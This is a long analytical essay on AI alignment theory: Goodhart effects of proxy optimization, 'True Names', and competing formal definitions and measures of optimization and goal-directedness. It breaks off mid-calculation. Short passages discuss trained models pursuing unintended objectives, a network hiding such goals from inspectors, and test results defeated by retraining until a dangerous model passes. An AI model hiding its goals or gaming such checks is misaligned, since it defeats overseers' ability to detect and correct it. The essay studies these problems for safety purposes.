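Neth's main example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, both at least 0. True utility is $x + y$ and the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximizes happiness alone and ends up with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$.

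Whether this is a disaster depends on where they started. If they start with 3 each of happiness and beauty, they can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. Raising happiness further reduces beauty, and the total eventually falls to 4.25. If they start with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 6 before falling to 4.25, slightly above where it began. In both cases, the proxy tracks the total at first, but the happiness score doesn't show when it stops doing so.

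Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which the damage can grow without limit, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough. If beauty could go down to −10, for example, the total would end at about −5.7. Neth objects that features may not be able to fall that far, and that the condition excludes any true utility function with a lower bound, even though maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too. Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy ignores is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The starting point of 3 and 3 meets the condition, but 2 and 2 doesn't.

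This result supports Wentworth's second premise, but it concerns the long run, and Neth notes that it does not show how quickly the harm arrives. It also assumes that someone can keep shifting resources between features until the proxy reaches its maximum.

An alternative to True Names is what Neth calls "chill optimization", which means maximizing an ordinary proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires someone to notice that things are getting worse, which is hard if they used a proxy because they couldn't measure what they cared about. It also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off.

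*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tries to say how far one can safely go. It treats the true reward and the proxy as two directions, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and considers an agent that repeatedly changes its policy in whatever way raises the proxy fastest. Its bound on the remaining shortfall in true reward is

$$\text{shortfall} \le D - d\cos\theta,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two policies, $d$ is the distance the agent has moved, and both rewards have length 1. If $D = 10$ and $d = 6$, an angle of 60 degrees gives a shortfall of at most 7, and an angle of 90 degrees gives 10, which is no better than not having moved.

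The proof counts $\cos\theta$ units of true reward for every unit of distance the agent moves. This is correct while the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction, but not after a constraint has bent its path. In the example with happiness and beauty, the angle is 45 degrees. Going from 2 and 2 to the final state covers a distance of 3.0, so the formula gives a gain of 2.1, but the actual gain on the same scale is 0.18. This error matters because the path bends exactly where the budget runs out and the proxy begins to mislead, which is where reliable reasoning is most needed.

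### Does mutual information meet the standard?

The most persistent objection in the comments was to Wentworth's example. The objector argued that nobody can confirm that two physical signals have zero mutual information, because that would take infinitely many measurements. They imagined tossing two independent fair coins three times each and getting heads, heads, tails from both. Estimating from those tosses alone gives 0.92 bits of mutual information, although the true value is 0.

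Wentworth replied that nobody can decide in general whether a program will run forever, yet programmers routinely write programs that stop. Similarly, an engineer can design a device with almost no leakage without a method for measuring leakage in every possible device. The objector answered that a programmer can read the program, whereas we know a physical device only through finitely many observations. Another reader pointed out that a thick enough lead wall would be enough, since "zero" in engineering means zero within some tolerance.

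If a device's radio signal carries 0.01 bits of information about a secret that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an eavesdropper can guess the secret correctly at most 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. For a single transmission, that leak seems tolerable, and it is an error of approximation in Wentworth's sense. But if the device sends the same secret a thousand times with independent noise, an eavesdropper who takes a majority vote can be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The acceptable leak per transmission therefore depends on the number of transmissions, and an engineer who knows the definition can calculate it.

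Another commenter found a gap. Let the secret key be a random bit, let the device's electricity use be another random bit, and let the radio emit 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use alone has any mutual information with the key, but anyone who observes both can work out the key. The formula is still correct, because the mutual information between the key and the *pair* of signals is 1 bit, but the engineer applied it to too few variables. A defender of True Names in the same discussion conceded something similar about channels that nobody has thought of, such as vibrations. An exact definition can rule out every way of exploiting the signals in the model, but it can only help people look for signals they left out.

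### Concepts that may have no exact form

Mutual information might also be an unusually lucky case. One reader asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be, given that the animals called crabs look alike but don't form one natural group, and ghosts don't exist. The reader also mentioned tiling agents, an exact formal model of agents that build successors. The model is about agents that can rigorously prove things about their successors, which isn't what people care about. A formula like this can survive any amount of optimization and still describe the wrong thing, so a robust definition still needs to be compared with intuitive cases.

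One reply conceded the point about crabs but suggested that something related, such as how crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals, might have an exact form. It added that most concepts look messy before someone understands them, and that Newton's early notes on optics are largely a list of facts. Wentworth listed many vague ideas that people eventually made exact, including temperature, force, probability and continuity. *Agent foundations* adds the example of computation, arguing that its definition usefully captured what engineers wanted to build.

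These examples show that the search sometimes succeeds, but not how often it fails. Wentworth accepts that if many smart people with strong incentives looked for an exact form and didn't find one, that would be evidence that the concept is messy. He also thinks that very few people have the skill to find one, so past failures are weak evidence. That may be true, but it leaves a sceptic with almost no evidence to cite at present.

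Human values are a harder case than crabs. Wentworth suggests that even if they are messy, there may be an exact "pointer" to them, just as a competitive market with reputations produces valuable nails without anyone defining a valuable nail. A critic answered that this works only while factory owners aren't too clever and the economy isn't too irrational. Wentworth regards it as a strength that we can use the theory of markets to predict when the pointer will break. But a very capable AI system is much like an owner clever enough to get around the market, so the conditions the pointer needs may not hold. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026, argues that people's goals are also partly undetermined and open to manipulation, and that it is hard to find a principled line between advising someone and brainwashing them.

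"True Name" has no formal definition either. A commenter remarked that robustness to optimization is not the True Name of True Names, just as "robust to people trying to push it" is not the True Name of inertia, and Wentworth basically agreed. His practical test is whether proofs and experiments show that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. For example, a spring's extension is a convincing measure of force largely because the forces it gives reliably match mass times acceleration, as Newton's second law requires.

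### Which uses need a True Name

A definition needs to survive optimization when someone or something will optimize against it. The clearest case is a training target. If developers reward a system for satisfying a formula for corrigibility, training will favour whatever scores well, including any false positives it comes across. How accurate the formula must be depends on how wide the search is. Neth suggests comparing the utility lost in finding a better formula with the difference in utility between the best achievable state and the state reached by maximizing the proxy. In the example with happiness and beauty, that difference is 2.4 units, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units to learn the true utility function.

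A definition used in a safety guarantee must meet the same standard, for a different reason. If a theorem rules out shutdown resistance in every system that meets a definition, a single system that meets the definition but resists shutdown in practice refutes the claim about real shutdown, even if nobody was looking for such a system. Restricting the theorem to a class of systems weakens this requirement, because the definition then only has to hold up within that class.

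A definition used only as a diagnostic can be much cruder, because it only has to be right about the systems an auditor is likely to meet. That is no longer enough if people select systems by their test results. Suppose a test catches 99 out of 100 dangerous models, and a company's training method produces only dangerous ones. If the company retrains until a model passes, it will need about 100 attempts on average, and the model it releases will be dangerous even though no one trained it to fool the test. Something similar is likely to happen if a regulator turns a diagnostic into a legal threshold. Inspecting trained networks for unintended goals, as Wentworth hopes to do, may also require the stricter standard, since a network might hide them.

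Definitions that only clarify a question don't need to be True Names. A reader asked Wentworth why most machine learning researchers manage without True Names for "agent" and "action", which they use constantly. A plausible answer is that they judge their methods by results on particular tasks, and nothing in those tasks rewards a program for exploiting a loose definition of "agent". If such a definition fails on a strange case, its author can revise it. Neth defends a similar practice with benchmarks for intelligence, against the charge that sceptics move the goalposts each time an AI system passes one. Replacing a benchmark is reasonable if it was only ever a proxy and the system has shown how to pass it without general intelligence. But a developer who has already trained a powerful system on a bad definition may not get the chance to revise it.

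## Definitions of optimization

Almost everyone agrees that a chess program that examines thousands of continuations and plays toward the best one is optimizing, and that a bottle cap isn't. People are less sure about a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, or a tree that grows back after being cut down. Researchers have tried to define optimization by a system's internal workings, by how improbable its results are, and by whether it recovers from disturbances. These approaches disagree about the ball and the tree. All three exclude the bottle cap, though one needs an extra condition to do so.

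### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The chess program qualifies, but the cap and the ball don't, because they don't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude plants, which they think only carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

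*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Daniel Filan, 2018) argues against definitions that compare the world with and without the system. Under such a definition, a system optimizes something to the extent that the thing does much better than it would if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would then be an optimizer, because without it the water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski and adds one about his own liver. If his liver stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would suffer, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan wanted a definition that developers could check by reading a program, since one reason to define optimization is to avoid running programs that turn out to be optimizers.

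If optimization is defined as internal search, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it chooses its actions. Suppose one program plays noughts and crosses by searching through every continuation before each move, and another looks up its moves in a table made by running the first program on every position. The two play identical games, but only the first is an optimizer. This distinction seems right if the aim is to predict what happens in new conditions. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program plays well again after a small edit to its objective, but the second needs a whole new table.

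The definition also counts some trivial programs as optimizers. A spreadsheet function that returns the largest number in a column qualifies because it goes through the possible outputs and picks the one that scores highest. The definition may also miss some optimizers, which matters more to an auditor choosing networks to inspect. For example, a program can minimize $x^2 - 6x$ by setting the derivative, $2x - 6$, to zero and solving for $x$, which gives the right answer, 3, without comparing any candidates. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for what worries them, a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective.

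It is also unclear what makes a representation explicit in a network of several billion numbers. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that avoids his counterexamples and that people could check from a system's mechanism.

### Improbable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ignores the mechanism and looks at results. His measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the system under study had not acted. The optimization power of reaching outcome $x$ is

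$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)},$$

where $P$ is the baseline probability. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best, the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the system gets 2 bits.

This number alone would make the bottle cap an optimizer. If an open bottle kept its water one time in sixteen, the cap would score 4 bits. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that the system have no better description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. The cap fails this condition because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description, and the ball fails because it just rolls downhill. Filan accepts that the cap is a weak counterexample to Yudkowsky for this reason, but he is uncomfortable with the condition. He thinks a system that optimizes badly, in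 complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimizer.

Under this condition, whether the chess program counts as an optimizer depends on the observer. A spectator can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, so for the spectator it is an optimizer. Someone with the source code and a fast computer can predict every move without mentioning winning. The tree's status likewise depends on how much biology the observer knows. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this part of his account is about what an observer knows. But an auditor inspecting an AI system has the program, so the condition may exclude exactly the systems the auditor is looking for.

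A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 review of such measures, objected that if you know everything, nothing is an optimizer. Another replied that the bits only measure how surprised you would be if you assumed there was no optimizer, and you can make that assumption whatever you know. On this view, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how far it moves, as length measures the size of an object. This keeps the number usable by dropping the extra condition, so the bottle cap still has its 4 bits.

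The measured optimization power depends heavily on the baseline. If you would have a taco by default half the time in Berkeley but only once in 1,024 times in the desert, then having a taco counts as 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 in the desert. That may be reasonable, since tacos are harder to get in the desert. The commenter who gave this example also gave a more awkward one, in which one button gives you the best possible world and the button beside it gives you a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization power, even though both are equally easy to press. The commenter thought finding the right baseline was basically the entire problem.

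Choosing a baseline can even be circular. Yudkowsky describes a friend who drives him to the airport through streets he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random, but Yudkowsky already believes his friend knows the way. To get the baseline, he has to remove the friend's competence from his beliefs and leave everything else unchanged, so he must identify the optimizer before he can measure it.

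In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later gave a false negative for definitions that compare a system with its absence. He imagines playing Go fairly well while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, but he isn't trying to lose. Yudkowsky's measure assigns Filan's win 0.014 bits if Shin would win 99 percent of the time in his place, but 10 bits if the baseline is random moves with no master in the room and those would win one game in a thousand. Both baselines seem to fit the phrase "if he had not acted".

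A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. One of Yudkowsky's readers supposed that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. In that case, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though luck has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of equaling or beating it, because an optimizer would have done better. The formula is fine as a measure of how small a target was hit, but to infer that an optimizer was involved, we also need to know how well optimizers in that setting usually score.

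### Returning to a target set

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed looking at a whole physical system instead of dividing it into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. He calls a system an *optimizing system* if it tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by reducing $(x^2-2)^2$ step by step. With a step size of 0.05, each new estimate is

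$$x - 0.05 \times 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41, and they settle at 1.4142. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next estimate is 1.2 and the program recovers. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. From −1 the program settles at minus the square root of 2, and from 0 it never moves, because the slope there is zero. Flint's claim that any starting number will do therefore isn't quite right, but these exceptions only make the basin smaller than he thought.

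By Flint's definition, the ball and the valley are an optimizing system, and so are the tree and its soil. He excludes the capped bottle because its target set (all the water inside) is the same as its basin, and because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. A drawback is that the definition also excludes a highly capable AI, imagined by one reader, whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position until something disturbs it. The AI is excluded because its target set is also its whole basin.

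The chess program counts as an optimizing system only together with its opponent. If the opponent is weak, the game tends toward a win for the program even if someone moves a few pieces, so the program and its opponent together are an optimizing system. The game no longer tends toward that result when the same program plays a stronger opponent. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles his Go example well, with a similar condition on the opponent.

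Flint rejects the question about the liver. Someone earning money in an economy is part of an optimizing system, but he says that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is a good answer for the liver, but developers who worry about a hidden optimizer are asking about a part, the network they are going to deploy. Flint warns that such questions don't always have an answer, so for these developers he has changed the subject, in Strawson's sense.

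The three approaches give these verdicts:

| | Internal search | Improbability, with the extra condition | Return to a target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | No | No | Yes |
| Tree | No | Depends on the observer | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes, if it searches | Depends on the observer | Yes, with a weak opponent |

A later reviewer of Flint's essay points out that the definition isn't new, which Flint acknowledges. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes by fixed rules, already use the term *attractor* for a set of states that nearby states move toward. The reviewer also argues that the words "despite disturbances" are redundant, since the tendency must continue as long as the disturbance leaves the system in its basin. This is correct for a single disturbance, but repeated disturbances can keep a system from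 reaching its target even if it never leaves the basin. If someone resets the square-root program to 2 after every step, it goes from 2 to 1.2 and back forever. The words could therefore add something if Flint said how often disturbances may come, but he doesn't.

The more serious criticism is that the definition leaves out learning, which the reviewer considers essential to agency. If we study "optimization risks" in Flint's sense, we have to include pandemics, runaway global warming, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of a more stable kind of space expands and destroys everything in its path. These examples fit the definition. For instance, if doctors cure half the people infected in the early weeks of an epidemic, the number of cases usually climbs again. Flint might reply that he explicitly calls agents a smaller class than optimizing systems. But he also said that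 optimizing systems deserve special study because of their power to reshape the world, and it's hard to see what precautions would work against both a virus and a scheming AI system.

Flint's attempt to grade optimizing systems has the problem that adding irrelevant parts to a system can raise its grade. A system would naturally count as stronger if its basin is much larger than its target set. Suppose a ball can start in any of eight places and always ends in one. Now add ten switches that a spring resets to "off" at every moment. There are now $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ starting configurations and still only one target, so the ratio rises from 8 to 8,192, or from 3 bits to 13, though nothing of interest has changed. A reader who raised this objection suggested using the simplest description of the system, but that helps only if people agree on which description is simplest.

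### Declaring the outcome to be the target

One objection to definitions of optimization is that, whatever a system does, someone can say afterward that it was optimizing for that outcome. This resembles the claim that all behavior maximizes some utility function. *Defining optimization* mentions the objection among the difficult cases and does not treat it as a serious challenge, but says a good definition has to deal with it.

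Yudkowsky's answer uses message length. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting sequence was the best possible. The outcome scores 30 bits, but describing the coin's supposed target means sending the whole sequence, which also takes about 30 bits, so assuming a target doesn't shorten the message. If the coin had landed heads 30 times, the target "all heads" would be a very short message, though "it always lands heads" would work just as well without assuming a target. This answer rules out declared targets as long as describing the target takes about as many bits as the outcome scores.

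The objection doesn't apply to the internal search definition, which requires the objective to be in the system before anything happens. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point when they note that the claim that a bottle cap's behavior maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap is trivially true in every situation and therefore uninformative.

Billiard balls bouncing around a table satisfy Flint's definition of an optimizing system, although he says they are not one. His definition excludes a target that somebody declares after a single run, since a disturbed system would usually end up somewhere else. He rules out the billiard table because pushing one ball makes them all come to rest in different places. But we could also choose "every ball is at rest" as the target set. The balls reach it from any positions and speeds, even after a push, and it is tiny compared with all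 the combinations of position and speed. Flint's claim that the table isn't robust in any respect is therefore wrong. The definition allows this target, and we would reject it only because we see a win at chess as a natural thing to aim at and stillness as a boring one. As one of Flint's readers noted, that judgment depends on what the observer has seen before.

Some people would require the target to be simple. A reply to Filan's Go example takes this line and then finds a difficulty in it. Alice likes paintings and has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but they were lying, and it destroys them. She presses it regularly. The simplest target that fits the results is the destruction of paintings, which is the opposite of what Alice wants. To do better we would have to work out what she believes,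 and no definition that considers only outcomes can do that. (Stillness is also a perfectly simple target, so simplicity wouldn't exclude the billiard table.)

### Six requirements for a measure

Wentworth's advice is to look for arguments that single out one formula (see the section on tests). *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sought such a formula for optimization, like the one Shannon found for information. It began by extending Yudkowsky's measure from outcomes to actions, averaging the bits over the outcomes an action might produce. This uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so the authors also wanted a version that depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

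They tried measuring the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upward, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. They rejected this formula because they thought anyone could make the score arbitrarily low by adding an imaginary outcome with probability zero and a hugely negative utility. Adding such an outcome doesn't have that effect. Take three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Reaching the best one scores $\log_2(7/4) \approx 0.81$ bits. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the score rises to 1.58, and it stays close to that figure however bad the impossible outcome becomes, because the formula approaches Yudkowsky's. An impossible outcome still shouldn't double the score, so they were right to reject the formula, though the reason is slightly different from the one they gave.

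They also considered a result of Wentworth's that translates utility into bits by giving each outcome a probability proportional to $2^u$. One extra unit of expected utility then corresponds to one extra bit. But multiplying every utility by 10 would give ten times as many bits, even though the preferences stay the same.

A sequel in August 2023 stated the requirements formally. Let $p$ be the baseline distribution, $q$ and $r$ the distributions that two actions produce, $u$ the utility function, and $E_q u$ the expected utility under $q$. The measure $M(p, q, u)$ should satisfy the following:

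1. Continuity: $M$ has no sudden jumps as $p$, $q$ or $u$ changes.
2. Scaling: multiplying $u$ by a positive number doesn't change $M$.
3. Translation: adding a constant to $u$ doesn't change $M$.
4. Zero: $M(p,q,u) = 0$ whenever $E_q u = E_p u$.
5. Monotonicity: $M(p,q,u) > M(p,r,u)$ whenever $E_q u > E_r u$.
6. Linearity: for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, $M(p, \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r, u) = \lambda M(p,q,u) + (1-\lambda) M(p,r,u)$.

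Scaling and translation matter because neither changes the preferences that a utility function represents. Linearity means that the score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, just as entropy is the average information in a message. An informal seventh requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird.

The authors proved that the six formal requirements leave only expected utility on a new scale. By linearity, $M$ must be the average under $q$ of some score for each outcome. By monotonicity, averages of this score rank all distributions in the same order as averages of $u$. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that two functions can do this only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The requirement about zero fixes the constant. What remains is

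$$M(p,q,u) = \frac{E_q u - E_p u}{k(p,u)},$$

where $k$ is a positive scale that doubles when all the utilities double and stays the same when they all shift. The authors call this moderately strong evidence that no measure can also be interesting, since somebody could still find a clever choice of $k$. But $k$ doesn't depend on $q$. For a given baseline and utility function, every such measure ranks the available actions exactly as expected utility does, so a clever $k$ could only help to compare one problem with another.

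The theorem needs a small repair to exclude utility functions that rate every outcome equally, because *no* measure meets all six requirements if they are allowed. If we multiply $u$ by smaller and smaller positive numbers, the scaling requirement keeps $M$ the same. In the limit every outcome is worth 0, so all distributions have equal expected utility and $M$ must be 0. By continuity, $M$ must also be 0 for the original $u$, which contradicts monotonicity. The paper's example of a suitable scale, the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, also fails as written, because it is negative whenever the outcome subtracted is the better one. The difference in utility between the best and the worst outcome works.

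### Testing the older measures

Yudkowsky's measure, in its averaged form, meets the requirements on scaling, translation and linearity but fails the other three. The counterexample to monotonicity uses the same outcomes, which have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome. The default chance of doing at least that well is 2/3, so this action scores $\log_2(3/2) \approx 0.58$ bits. Another action is an even gamble between the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, and the best, which scores $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, so it averages 0.79. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the certain outcome. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 2.33 and scores 0.72 bits, so the gamble gets a positive score, and a higher one than doing nothing, even though it makes things worse on average.

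No measure that uses only the order of the outcomes avoids this problem. If we change the middle utility from 3 to 1, the order stays the same, so any such measure gives the same scores. But the gamble is now better, with an expected utility of 2 against 1, so whichever action the measure prefers, it is wrong in one of the two cases. Continuity also fails. If we raise the middle utility gradually from 3 to 4, the score for reaching the third outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58.

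In 2012, Alex Altair suggested defining optimization by the rate of change of expected utility relative to its current size. The sequel's version fails only the translation requirement. In the example, the certain outcome scores $(3 - 2.33)/2.33 \approx 0.29$, but adding 10 to every utility lowers the score to 0.05.

One may also doubt the requirements. For the goal of maximizing expected income, one reader compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, monotonicity requires it to count as more optimization, yet the robbery is probably harder to pull off. One of the authors answered that we may want to credit only useful optimization, but found the objection reasonable. The objection suggests that people use "optimization" for two concepts, how difficult a system's achievement is and how valuable it is. Altair has since argued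 that optimization needs only an ordering, and on that view failing monotonicity is not a defect.

### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up linearity. His idea is to credit a system with the least disturbance to the baseline that would have achieved a result at least as good as its own. Any further disturbance was wasted motion. To measure disturbance he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions:

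$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}.$$

When expected utility rises from $E_p u$ to $E_q u$, the measure is the smallest value of $D(p \,\|\, p')$ among all distributions $p'$ with $E_{p'} u \ge E_q u$. When it falls, the measure is minus the smallest disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to at least its starting level, which is the smallest value of $D(q \,\|\, p')$ among all $p'$ with $E_{p'} u \ge E_p u$.

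In the example, the smallest change to the outcomes' probabilities that gives an expected utility of 3 sets them to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The certain outcome therefore scores about 0.14 bits.

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky, averaged | Utility gain ÷ (best − worst) | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
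| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the three actions correctly, and the authors prove that it meets the first five requirements. But it is not linear, so an action's score cannot be expressed as the average of scores given to individual outcomes.

A case with two outcomes brings out something stranger. Suppose a coin is fair by default, heads is better, and a system raises the chance of heads to 0.9. There is no less disturbing way to do as well, so the score is

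$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

The next table shows what happens as success becomes certain. The last column reverses the two distributions in the formula, using $D(p' \,\|\, p)$.

| Chance of heads | Yudkowsky, averaged | Garrabrant, as printed | Garrabrant, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
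| 0.999 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

As printed, the measure gives infinite credit for turning a coin so that it shows heads. Yudkowsky counts one bit for correctly setting a single switch that decides whether the world survives, and one bit seems sensible for the coin too. A defender could say that nothing is ever quite certain, and that each further nine of reliability is hard to get in engineering and so deserves its extra 1.66 bits. But the measure doesn't treat failure the same way. Lowering the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.1 scores −0.53, and making tails certain scores only −1. If the two distributions in the formula are swapped, the score for heads still rises with every improvement but stops at 1 bit, so the infinity seems to come from the order in which they were written. The paper allows other notions of disturbance, and none of the first five requirements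 decides between these two formulas for the coin. By the test in the section on requirements, Garrabrant's idea therefore determines a family of measures, and the choice of this one is ad hoc.

The authors stopped there and invited others to continue. They thought the most promising direction was to add a requirement about sequences, because Shannon had required that the information in two independent events equal the sum of the information in each.

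### What later work has used

Dozens of later posts link to *Measuring Optimization Power*, but few clearly depend on its formula. The study of requirements is one that does, because the counterexample with 0, 3 and 4 would not apply to a different formula. *Order-theoretic optimization*, by the same research group as *Defining optimization*, keeps part of Yudkowsky's approach. It puts the states of a system in an order and relates this to AI safety by observing that a person's values also rank states of the world as better or worse. The group also accepts that attractors are optimizers, and puts the more interesting cases in the narrower class of agents.

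Vika and Kumar built on Flint's definition in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which formally defines two of the properties by which Flint grades optimizing systems. They work in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Robustness concerns how much disturbance a system can absorb, and retargetability is whether a tiny change can give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because altering a few memory cells will make it take the vase elsewhere, but a ball in a valley isn't. Retargetability therefore separates the robot from the ball, which the basic definition doesn't, and it might also help with the viruses and vacuum bubbles. Vika and Kumar apply their definitions to only a few examples and speculate about how the two properties are related.

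The search definition has had a different kind of influence, in that people took up the worry that a trained model might do its own optimizing. In 2021, Filan interviewed Hubinger about it on his podcast, AXRP. Much of that discussion depends only on the idea that a trained model may pursue an objective its developers didn't choose. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and they say that this assumption needs further work. If it is false, the worry about unintended objectives would remain, but it would have to be stated with a different definition.

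## Definitions of goal-directedness

To judge whether a trained model pursues the wrong objective, we need to define what it means for a system to have an objective. Economists offer a simple definition, that a system has a goal if it maximizes expected utility. Some argue that capable AI systems will fit this definition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function. An agent with circular preferences can be led to accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Alignment researchers call arguments of this kind coherence arguments.

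In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that requiring an agent to maximize expected utility doesn't restrict its behavior at all. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that twitches on the ground. The twitching is optimal under a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* generalizes the example. Whatever an agent has done, it is coherent under a utility function that ranks that history above all others. This resembles the trick of declaring a system's outcome to have been its target. The post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that maximizing *some* utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed, and objects only that the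 argument misses an important connection between the two.

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value also makes all behavior optimal, including tossing a coin. So "maximizes some utility function" is a trivial definition for two reasons. The function can be so detailed that it copies the behavior, or it can be constant, so that any behavior maximizes it. Keeping utility functions in the definition requires restricting which goals count or scoring how well a goal explains what the system does, and probably both.

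### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. We can work from its physics or from what its designers built it to do, or we can treat it as having beliefs and goals and ask what it would sensibly do, which he called the intentional stance. Spectators at a chess match take this stance when they expect a program to rescue its threatened queen, since they could hardly predict the move from the voltages in its chips. MacDermott and colleagues adopt Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

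By this standard, the twitching creature has no goal. Writing down "do exactly what I do" as a utility function requires already knowing the next twitch, so the goal doesn't help predict the twitch. The undemanding utility function doesn't help either, because it makes every action equally likely.

Dennett's account differs from a more traditional one, on which a goal is an internal state that causes the action. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard stress in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the intentional stance allows several equally valid interpretations of one system, as long as each predicts well in its own context. On the traditional account, there should be a fact about which interpretation is right.

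### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the earlier example, a mouse sees which of two equally likely sides the cheese is on. The analyst treats the mouse's direction as a decision and proposes a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next the analyst works out how a system with that utility function would behave. It would be too strict to assume that it always does the best thing, because a single mistake would then refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of expected utility the mouse could attain, and for each level they take the most random behavior that attains it. The most random behavior is the one with the highest entropy, and they choose it because it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well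 it does. For a single decision, these behaviors all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,E[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,E[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $s$ is what the mouse sees, $d$ is an option, and $\beta$ is a number that says how reliably the mouse picks better options. With $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, with a very large $\beta$ it almost always chooses the best option, and with a negative $\beta$ it favors the worst.

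The score is the predictive success of the best member of this family, compared with guessing. If there are $n$ options, it is

$$\max_\beta\; E_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n},$$

where $E_\pi$ averages over what the mouse actually does. When there are several decisions, the analyst adds up their contributions. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The best $\beta$ is about 0.69, where the model also predicts 0.8, and the score is

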